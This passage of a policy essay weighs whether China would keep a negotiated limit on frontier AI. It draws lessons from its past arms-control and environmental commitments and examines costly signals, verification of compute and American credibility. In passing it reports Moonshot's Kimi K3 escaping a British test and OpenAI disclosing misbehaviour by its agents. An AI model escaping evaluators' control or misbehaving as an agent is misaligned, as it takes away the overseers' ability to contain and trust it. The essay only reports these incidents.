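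Chinese officials were again careful about wording, describing the reactor sale as "suspended" while Washington said it had ended. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members may sell reactors only to countries that open all their declared nuclear facilities to inspectors. Three weeks before the group admitted it, China signed a contract for a reactor in Pakistan, which did not meet that condition. That contract was exempt because it predated China's membership, and China later stretched the exemption to cover two more reactors.

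### The nuclear test ban, 1996

China accepted a military disadvantage when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It had tested 45 times since 1964, while the United States had tested more than 1,000 times, so a ban would preserve America's lead in knowledge about warheads. In *Ascending Order* (2022), Rohan Mukherjee describes China as the biggest potential spoiler when the talks began. China had long seen test bans as a trick by the larger nuclear powers to protect their lead, which is close to what Chinese newspapers now say about Amodei's plan.

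China's weapons scientists argued that the country was not technically ready to stop testing. They feared that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without tests, and might also build missile defences that China could not penetrate. The leaders sided with the Foreign Ministry, which answered that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake. The ministry also argued that a treaty would help create peaceful conditions for economic growth and encourage the United States and Russia to disarm.

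But China first gave its scientists time to test. It held six nuclear tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its usual rate. Meanwhile, its negotiators in Geneva slowed the test-ban talks by asking for an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and raising difficulties over inspections. In June 1996 China announced that it would test only once more, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections.

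In *Social States*, Alastair Iain Johnston uses China's behaviour in security institutions to explain why governments sometimes cooperate when it is not in their material interest. He studies three processes: mimicking, in which newcomers copy other delegations; social influence, in which officials seek approval and avoid disgrace without changing their minds; and persuasion, in which they come to share the views of the people they work with. Johnston attributes China's acceptance of the nuclear test ban mainly to social influence. He finds better evidence of persuasion among the Chinese diplomats who attended a regional security forum in South-East Asia.

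The circumstances fit his explanation. After France's last nuclear test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Much of the criticism of its tests came from developing countries, which China claimed to speak for. Crowds also protested at Chinese embassies in Central Asia, near the test site. When China announced that it would stop testing, it said it was responding partly to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

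Johnston's evidence is hard to check. In *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of Johnston's book, Olson (2012) notes that the book rests largely on anonymous interviews from 1996 to 2001 about a very secretive part of the government. Olson also points out that China refused to sign the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, although most of the world supported it. The two cases may be compatible, because the United States and Russia also stayed out of the landmine treaty, and China probably finds it easier to stand apart from world opinion when other great powers do the same.

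Several other explanations are possible, and some suggest that China paid less for its good standing than it seemed to:

- China may already have had the warheads it needed. In 1999 its government said that it had mastered the neutron bomb and the design of small warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. That same year a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which could also have reduced its need for tests.
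- Japan applied financial pressure. It froze its grants to China in 1995 over the tests, and opened talks on a loan package of about $5.3 billion after China signed the treaty.
- The United States may have offered technology. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article, recalls a newspaper report that Defense Secretary William Perry offered China the means to simulate tests by computer in 1994.

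The timing suggests that neither Japan's aid freeze nor any offer from Perry fully explains China's support for a test ban. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account published by CISAC at Stanford, quotes China's promise in October 1993, before the freeze or any such offer, to work for a treaty "no later than 1996". Either might still have affected the details, and some analysts think China cancelled a test in autumn 1995 because it feared losing more Japanese aid.

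A stronger alternative to Johnston's explanation is that China already had enough warheads to deter an attack, but both explanations could be true. If it did have enough, its leaders could act out of concern for their reputation without giving up too much military strength. Gill and Medeiros find that Chinese officials justified the decision by the national interest, so there is little sign that the leaders had come to believe in disarmament.

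China's commitment not to test nuclear weapons has lasted thirty years, with one serious allegation of a breach. *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) reported that no signatory of the test-ban treaty had held a test explosion since signing. In February 2026, American officials accused China of a secret test in June 2020. China denied it, and the treaty's monitoring organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a test, though very small explosions can escape detection. The treaty has never come into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

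### The ozone layer, 1991 to the present

China at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs were cheap, most Chinese families did not yet own a refrigerator, and Western companies controlled many of the substitutes. In June 1990 the treaty's members agreed on a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined a year later.

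The Montreal Protocol combined subsidies with the threat of lost trade. It restricted members' trade with countries outside the treaty, first in ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs and then in goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. A Chinese manufacturer that wanted to export therefore had a reason to give up CFCs even without a subsidy.

Developing countries also got more time. China had to freeze its use of CFCs by 1999, halve it by 2005 and stop by 2010. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to shut down CFC production, in yearly instalments that depended on outside audits of the previous year's cuts. China closed its remaining plants in July 2007, two and a half years early. In 2013 the fund approved up to $385 million more to end production of the next generation of harmful chemicals by 2030.

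In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that annual emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. Reported production was close to zero, a sign that someone was cheating. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. Some officials in these provinces had under-reported air pollution a few years earlier.

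The Chinese government said the illegal production it found was too small to explain the rise, but after outsiders published independent measurements of the gas, it inspected foam makers and punished offenders. Data from the same instruments, reported by Sunyoung Park and colleagues in 2021, showed that by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their level before the increase. The illegal production was a serious breach by companies, but there is no good evidence that the central government approved it.

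### Commercial hacking, 2015

The United States came closest to relying on threats alone in its dispute with China over the theft of business secrets. A few weeks before Xi's state visit in September 2015, American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage, though they did not rule out ordinary spying.

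The threat of sanctions met most of Schelling's conditions for compelling a rival. The demand was narrow, the visit set a deadline, and China could avoid the sanctions by agreeing. Because the promise also bound the United States, Xi could present it as an agreement between equals. Washington gave up nothing by agreeing, since American officials said their agencies did not steal secrets for companies.

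In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye counted break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese state interests, and found that the monthly number fell by about 90 per cent in two years. The steepest decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi Jinping promised in September 2015 that China would not support the hacking of companies for commercial gain. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corruption, which gave officers a reason to stop stealing for private clients. Part of the measured drop may also reflect hackers getting better at hiding. The promise therefore probably confirmed a change already under way, and the earlier prosecutions may have helped cause it.

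The improvement lasted perhaps two years. In November 2018, a few months after the tariff war started, a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China was violating the agreement. The next month, US prosecutors charged two hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security over a campaign that had continued while the agreement was in place.

### Limits China refused

China has never agreed to limit the number of its nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" cuts, according to Gill and Medeiros, who thought it might later add conditions about the quality of weapons. Washington and Moscow have since cut their stockpiles by far more than half, but China still refuses to join talks. In July 2020 Fu Cong, who then ran the Foreign Ministry's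 arms control department, said China would be happy to join if the United States came down to China's level. China's arsenal has grown quickly. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. China Books Review's *The Bomb is Back* treats China's nuclear restraint as a myth that hides the danger of this growth.

Beijing has also used arms control talks to protest about Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation because of American weapons sales to the island. The consultations had begun only the previous November. In 1992 China had left talks on arms control in the Middle East after Washington approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and in the late 1990s it stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register because the United States had listed exports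 to Taiwan there. China can still make a promise after such a walkout, as it did when Biden and Xi made the Lima statement on nuclear command four months after the 2024 suspension.

### What preceded lasting compliance

| Case | What China gave up | Threat | Offer | What China wanted anyway | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile sales | Export income | Sanctions, no satellites | Relief from both | Better relations with Washington | Fewer complete missiles, but continued sales of parts and know-how |
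| Nuclear trade with Iran | Two projects and future sales | Sanctions | US reactor trade and a summit | Better relations with Washington | Good on large projects, poor on small shipments |
| Nuclear tests | Further improvement of warheads | Loss of Japanese aid | Nothing confirmed | Standing, and peace for economic growth | Thirty years, with one disputed accusation |
| CFCs | A cheap chemical | Limits on trade | Money and extra time | Modern industry and export markets | Early phase-out, then a breach and its repair |
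| Commercial hacking | Stolen technology | Sanctions | A smooth state visit | Control over military hackers | About two years |
| Limits on warheads | Nothing | No specific penalty | A place in the talks | A larger arsenal | China refused |

The six cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but the two commitments that lasted best, on nuclear tests and CFCs, had features that the promises on missiles and hacking lacked. Nearly every important country accepted the same rule, and outsiders could measure explosions or gases without entering China. China also had its own reasons to comply after the original pressure eased. The 2015 hacking promise bound both the Chinese and US governments, but neither could easily check it, and China had little reason to keep it when relations with Washington worsened.

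American sanctions, or the threat of them, were effective at getting China to make promises. They preceded its pledges on missiles in 1991, 1994 and 2000, and on hacking in 2015. Washington then gave relief as soon as China made the promise, so China had its reward before it had to comply. The ozone fund, by contrast, paid after an audit. This supports the staged exchanges that advocates of a bargain recommend, and suggests that the timing of a reward may matter as much as its size.

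Medeiros and Johnston are probably both right, because they explain different cases. The pressure over missiles and Iran came almost entirely from the United States, and China treated its promises as part of its relationship with Washington. Much of the world pressed China over nuclear testing, so Beijing could not remove that pressure by improving relations with one government. Johnston's explanation also fits China's demand for equal standing in AI. Mukherjee argues that a rising power is more likely to cooperate with an institution that is open to it and treats it fairly, and China took part in the test-ban negotiations throughout.

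Officials with a stake in compliance may have helped too. China's Foreign Ministry created an arms control department in 1997, and its diplomats became a counterweight to the arms companies. But the department did not control those companies, some of which objected when the government stopped cruise missile sales to Iran. The Chinese government is similarly divided on AI, between regulators who worry about loss of control and ministries that want AI in every industry.

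### How frontier AI differs

Frontier AI is worth much more to China than anything it gave up in these cases. Missile exports supported a few struggling research academies, and refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with other chemicals. No substitute offers the economic and military benefits of frontier AI without the danger. Even a generous fund could not compensate China for giving up a technology that its leaders expect to transform the economy, though it might pay for testing and safeguards.

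China is also much harder to pressure now than it was in the 1990s. In 1997 its economy was about a ninth the size of America's at market exchange rates, and by 2024 it was nearly two-thirds. During the 1990s Congress reconsidered China's normal trading status every year, and China wanted to join the World Trade Organization. Japanese loans mattered enough to China to complicate its nuclear testing. Washington no longer has comparable leverage, and China can now retaliate by withholding rare earths.

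When China stopped testing nuclear weapons, it accepted permanent second place to the United States, which Goldstein and Salib think it would reject in any AI deal. It may have accepted this because it needed only enough weapons to make an attack too risky, not as many as the United States had. Chinese leaders might also accept a limit on AI while still behind if they think some level of AI is enough. But if they think the leader in AI will take everything, second place would look far more dangerous than it did with warheads. China's current nuclear build-up suggests that its leaders' view of what is enough can change.

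China knew roughly when the nuclear test ban would come and used the time from 1994 to 1996 to test twice as often. A limit on AI training announced a year ahead could cause a similar rush in both countries, with developers starting to train their largest and least carefully tested models just before the deadline.

Checking compliance with limits on AI would be harder than in any of the cases that lasted. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, and a station in South Korea can measure CFC-11 that drifts over from China, but training an AI model gives off no gas that a neighbouring country could sample. Even with that station, researchers took more than five years to report the rise in CFC-11. In the hypothetical example of staged chip licences, the United States would need two and a half years of throttling to cancel the gain from five years of cheating.

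Enforcing limits on frontier AI would be easier in one respect, because few companies develop it. Trade reform in the 1980s created thousands of Chinese companies that could export a sensitive part, and Beijing lacked the resources even to inform them all of the rules. By contrast, it could gather the heads of all six leading AI developers in one room. That advantage lasts only while the most capable models need so many chips that few companies can build them, and those companies don't release the weights. A released model resembles missile know-how more than a complete missile, because recipients can keep using and improving it after the supplier has promised to stop providing it.

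## What genuine willingness would require and how it could be recognised

A government is genuinely willing to accept a limit on AI if it would keep the limit even when breaking it would benefit the government and might go undetected. China's past conduct does not settle whether it would meet that standard. Its best record is on nuclear testing, where foreign instruments would probably have detected a violation, so that record shows only that China can keep a promise that requires sacrifice when others are monitoring it.

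Suppose that China would gain B by breaking a limit, and that the United States would notice with probability v and impose a penalty P. Chinese leaders may also think that the breach would endanger China itself, by an amount H. They keep the limit when

vP + H > B

If the benefit of a breach (B) is 20 and the penalty if caught (P) is 40, leaders who see no danger in the breach itself will keep the limit only if the chance of detection is above 50 per cent. If they put the danger at 12, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. If they put it above 20, they will keep the limit even with no chance of detection, and only then are they fully willing.

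An agreement can work long before that point is reached. The Center for American Progress argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. Good detection of violations can make up for weak conviction, but the United States could detect little today, so an early agreement on frontier AI would depend heavily on what Chinese leaders believe.

### What would have to be true in Beijing

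Genuine willingness would require China's leaders to believe that the danger is both real and near. A government that expects a catastrophe in 2040 can cheat on an agreement in 2027 and still expect to stop in time to prevent it.

They would also have to believe that the limit would not fix China in second place. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side. He traces official wariness to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues, like McGuire, that a comfortable American lead would make China likelier to cooperate. Both may be right, since a wide American lead could bring China into negotiations and then make it suspicious of any agreement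 that preserved the lead. A limit with an expiry date might ease that suspicion.

Chinese leaders would also need to expect the United States to keep its side of the bargain. In the earlier example of two governments that both fear a race, holding back made sense for each only if it was more than 80 per cent sure the other would hold back too.

Willing leaders also need officials and companies that can carry out a limit. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that China has built a system to control dangerous models about as smoothly as a country can. Companies already run many tests and submit the results before releasing a model. But he says they spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content, so the officials who receive the results have little practice judging whether a model might escape.

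Finally, somebody has to be able to detect a breach. Even a Chinese government that would keep its word unobserved would need this to find out what its own companies were doing, as it did with the foam makers that used banned CFC-11, and to satisfy itself that the Americans were complying.

### Forty-three speeches and one act

An American official can't observe most of these beliefs and has to infer them from what China says and does. Suppose the official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Beijing is sincere, and Xi then gives a speech about keeping AI under human control. If 95 per cent of sincere governments would give such a speech, and so would 90 per cent of insincere ones, the official should raise the estimate to only 41 per cent. An act that half of sincere governments would take, but only 5 per cent of insincere ones, would raise it from 40 to 87 per cent.

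| What the official sees | Sincere governments | Insincere governments | Belief in sincerity, starting from 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speech | 95 per cent | 90 per cent | 41 per cent |
| No speech | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| The act | 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 87 per cent |
| No act | 50 per cent | 95 per cent | 26 per cent |

It would take 43 independent speeches to have the same effect as the one act. Chinese speeches are far from independent, since officials repeat Xi's phrases.

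The act is informative because few insincere governments would imitate it. Specialists call such an act a costly signal, because an insincere party would lose too much by copying it. If 20 per cent of insincere governments would do the same, the act would raise the official's belief to only 63 per cent. An American who wants to judge a Chinese gesture should therefore ask what a government that meant to cheat would have lost by making it.

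### Which costly acts have occurred

Withholding a valuable model would be a sign of genuine willingness. The chatbot delays of 2023, which Sheehan puts at three to six months, show that Beijing can hold up an industry it wants to promote. But they are weak evidence of concern about dangerous AI, because the regulators were mostly worried about what chatbots would say. Tencent and Moonshot's removal of hacking skills this autumn and Z.ai's two-week delay come closer, but companies made those decisions, and a two-week delay sacrifices little.

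A better test of Beijing's willingness may come soon. A founder of Z.ai has predicted a Chinese model as good as Mythos before the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects one by February 2027. ChinaTalk sketched three outcomes in July: the company publishes the model as usual, the government gives it to ministries and trusted companies first, or outsiders hear only rumours of it. In the last two cases Beijing would be withholding a valuable model, but even an insincere government would gladly do that to keep a cyberweapon for itself. Withholding is evidence of genuine willingness only if the state also gives up some use of the model, for example by delaying its own deployment until outside testers have finished.

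China could also show willingness by reporting a damaging incident at home, most convincingly one that foreigners could not otherwise have discovered. Moonshot's silence about Kimi K3's escape from a British test is slight evidence against expecting such a report. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer says that China takes AI risk seriously, and she thinks a major security incident could make Beijing much stricter about open-weight models. But China's handling of COVID-19 leads her to expect that it would close itself off rather than share what had happened. A serious accident could therefore make Chinese leaders more willing to accept limits while foreigners saw only more secrecy.

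Admitting inspectors would be the strongest of these signals. China already receives international inspectors at chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites, so it does not reject inspections on principle. The AI agreements that Trump and Xi announced this year include no similar arrangement.

None of these acts has clearly occurred because of a danger from frontier AI, though Chinese companies have taken weaker versions of the first. In the example, the absence of such an act lowers the official's belief from 40 per cent to 26. That is a reason for doubt but far from proof of bad faith, because half of sincere governments would not have acted either, and some may act in secret.

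### How rivals have tried to reassure each other

One side has to move first, and in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) the American psychologist Charles Osgood explained how a government might do so safely. The government announces a series of small conciliatory steps, explains their purpose in public, and invites its rival to respond in kind. It carries out each step on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing, but makes later steps larger only if the rival responds. It keeps enough weapons to defend itself throughout.

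Osgood's admirers often cite the summer of 1963. In June President John F. Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Ten days later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement, and in August they signed the partial test ban. Kennedy's pledge probably helped, but it came only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the two governments had already been negotiating for years.

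The political scientist Andrew Kydd is more sceptical of small steps. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he treats trust as a belief about whether the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A gesture builds trust only if a state that meant to exploit its rival would not make it.

Suppose a lasting AI agreement is worth 40 to the United States if it intends to comply, while a United States that intends to cheat would gain 25 by winning China's trust and abusing it. Either would make a concession that meant giving up 10, so China would learn nothing from it. Only an honest United States would give up 30, and neither would give up 45. If cheating were worth 50, no single concession could show China that the United States was honest, because a dishonest one would give up even more to be believed. Checks that caught cheating early would reduce the gain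 from cheating, so verification can make a concession more convincing even before there is an agreement.

In August 1985, the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing for about eighteen months. The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda and went on testing. Western opinion changed much more after two larger concessions. Gorbachev accepted the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States, and in 1988 he announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops. Kydd thinks concessions on this scale are the kind that end mistrust.

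His account and Osgood's are compatible if a series of small steps adds up to a large sacrifice. A country can begin with a step small enough that it could bear the loss, and keep going until a country that intended to cheat would have stopped.

### Has the United States already gone first?

One American company has taken steps of the kind Osgood described. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out measures that Anthropic has adopted on its own. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of the essay, Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse. It also bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to develop its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very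 substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is costly for Anthropic, so it is reasonable evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but Beijing can infer much less from it about the United States. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so American development as a whole has not obviously slowed. Anthropic also did not consult the US government's rivals or ask them for anything specific in return, which Osgood thought a first step should do.

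Some Chinese observers would be hard to reassure. According to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), the experts whom Global Times interviewed in September see an American pause and an American sprint as equally hostile. Only a step that visibly reduced the American lead or relaxed a restriction on China would contradict that view.

### How much of its lead would a slower America lose?

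ChinaTalk's December article argues that China probably would not take the lead if American companies slowed down, although most American politicians assume it would. The article begins with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch counts from the day a model becomes public, so the article says the true gap is probably about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

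It then estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The article starts from the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that distillation halves a 13-month lead. It puts China's gain somewhat higher, because a follower can also pick up ideas from published work, gossip or theft. It calls all of this, including distillation, "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another.

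IFP's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would shrink the American lead. If American laboratories stopped using half their compute for development, their compute advantage would fall from sixteenfold to eightfold. If distillation still recovered half of the lead, the gap would shrink from about six and a half months to about five. If they gave up three-quarters of their compute, the gap would be a little over three months. Delaying only public releases might not shrink it at all.

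Recent reports support the claim that China depends on American models. The Business Times reports that Z.ai has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because American safeguards against distillation have become more effective. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model. It also cites an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the gap between American and Chinese models could almost double without distillation.

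There are several objections:

- Chinese companies may simply use their compute better. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can run more experiments, and that Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too.
- The relation between compute and progress comes from the past. It might not hold once AI systems do most of the research, particularly if American companies restricted that kind of research and Chinese ones did not.
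- Followers can change their habits. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks copying can close the gap but not overtake the leader. A long American pause would give others a reason to follow him.
- A lead in months may be too simple a measure. Graham Webster of Stanford points out in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that Chinese open models already do things American ones can't, such as running on a user's own machines without the developer's permission.

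Americans also cannot both cut China off from their models and count on China to slow down when progress on those models slows. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the crackdown on distillation could widen the gap between American and Chinese models to nine months. That would give the United States a bigger lead to use up during a pause, but if China had learned to manage without American models, it would keep advancing in the meantime. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask how large the gap would be during a slowdown, and separate what China can do by itself from what it gets from the United States.

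ChinaTalk's argument shows that a modest American slowdown would probably not give China the lead, but it offers less support for the idea that such a slowdown would reassure China. A slowdown of a month or two is easier for Congress to accept, but by Kydd's reasoning it is also easier for a United States with bad intentions to adopt. If the delay affected only public releases and left the American lead intact, Chinese officials would have little reason to treat it as a concession.

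### What would count as slowing down?

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Carnegie researcher Anton Leicht says the industry must first agree on what pacing AI development means. It could mean a ceiling on what models can do, a limit on compute, or a rule about how companies divide resources between serving customers and developing new systems. Someone must then check compliance, perhaps independent evaluators inside each company, a government agency or the companies themselves. The government would also have to remove legal obstacles to coordination, such as antitrust law, and bind companies that refused to join. Leicht notes that a single large company outside the agreement would leave almost as much risk as before. He sees little interest from Trump and expects Congress to move too slowly.

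Scott Singer thinks Beijing rejected Amodei's appeal largely because of its rivalry with Washington, and that its position could well change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is plausible, and it would mean H in the formula could rise without American pressure or payment. But Chinese companies would have to look for those signs and tell the government about them.

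The choice of measure matters for the talks because some are much easier to check than others. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has since proposed one measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text during its initial training. That might help American companies compare their progress, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty by itself because a developer could report the figure for one model and hide a better one.

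### What outsiders could check

Compute is easiest to limit because it needs physical chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), whose draft treaty includes a two-country council, would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research, and use verification to make up for the lack of trust. But the two countries could verify compliance with only a small part of such an agreement using today's methods.

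| Object | What outsiders can learn today | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how many leading chips a few manufacturers make and sell | Many of the chips that smugglers have already moved |
| Data centres | The location and approximate power supply of very large sites, from satellite images and public records | Smaller sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Training runs | What the developer declares | Runs that the developer leaves out |
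| Models | The behaviour of models that anyone can use or download | Models that a company or ministry keeps to itself |

The uncertainty about how many chips China has is large compared with the number a cheat would need. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, about 16,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Beijing's draft export rules, in six months. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China would be enough for about eighty such runs at once. New chips would be easier to count because few factories make them, so a register started today would become more useful as the old chips wore out.

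Better methods are possible. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor chips from outside, and ways of getting information from people, such as whistleblower protections. Using several at once would make it harder to defeat them all. They warn, however, that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested. Singer likewise calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

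Whatever the technology, neither government would be likely to show the other such things as military and intelligence computing sites, model weights, the code and data behind a new model, and customers' private information. *MAD problem* reports that some people in China see even sharing safety data as a ruse to take Chinese secrets. Exempting military sites would leave a serious gap, because one site with 16,000 chips could do the forbidden training. The two countries might reduce the gap by counting the chips that enter an exempt site without asking what they are used for, but neither would find that easy to accept.

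Engineers can prepare verification methods before politicians reach an agreement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends that more teams build working designs to check specific claims. It cites as a precedent the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to compare their methods. In an AI equivalent, each country's engineers might try to hide a training run from the other's in a data centre that holds no secrets. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Willingness to take part would itself be moderate evidence of genuine willingness to cooperate, because a government that planned to cheat would be helping to build the tools to catch it.

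### What Beijing would need to see from Washington

Chinese officials can apply the same test to the United States, and they have reasons to doubt it. Trump rejects global rules on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China in the same CNBC interview in which he described the understanding on military AI. American policy can also change quickly. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) recounts how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June and had taken it offline by Friday, after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access in a private letter. That episode could give Chinese officials some reassurance that Washington is able to stop a powerful model within days. But the government acted without a published standard, so nobody abroad could predict when it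 would do so again.

Elections are a larger problem. China was a party to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018 although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. If Beijing thought Trump and his successor each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping an AI agreement, the chance that both would keep it would be 81 per cent. That is barely above the 80 per cent a frightened government needed for holding back to make sense. Adding a third president with the same odds would lower the chance to 73 per cent, which is below that threshold.

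China says publicly that it will judge the United States by what it does. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the relationship depended on "concrete action" to carry out what they had already agreed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the newspaper that Washington should take concrete steps to deal with the problems it had created, such as the November chip rule. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was encouraged that the Republicans' midterm losses had not changed Trump's approach to China, though this gives no assurance about Trump's successor.

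The two countries have almost opposite weaknesses as partners. A Chinese leader can keep a policy in place for a decade, but foreigners would struggle to see whether Chinese companies were obeying it. American policy is less durable, but an American breach would be harder to hide. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a call for tools to pace development, and some of them would probably report a breach. Parrack notes that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents, so American companies have already begun admitting to damaging incidents, which is the second kind of act that would make a Chinese commitment more believable. The United States mainly needs a way to check what Chinese companies are doing, while China mainly needs an American commitment that will survive an election.

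A law would meet that need better than a promise from Trump or a voluntary pause by Anthropic. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor, and to let an agency extend the wait. Such a law would bind Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and a later president could not repeal it alone. It might also be popular. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of American adults, including a majority in each party, said AI is developing too fast. Congress could still repeal the law, or a president could enforce it weakly, so Beijing would want to see the agency delay an American model at least once. Trump's signature would also be some evidence that he did not mean to race, because a president who did would have good reason to veto the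 bill.
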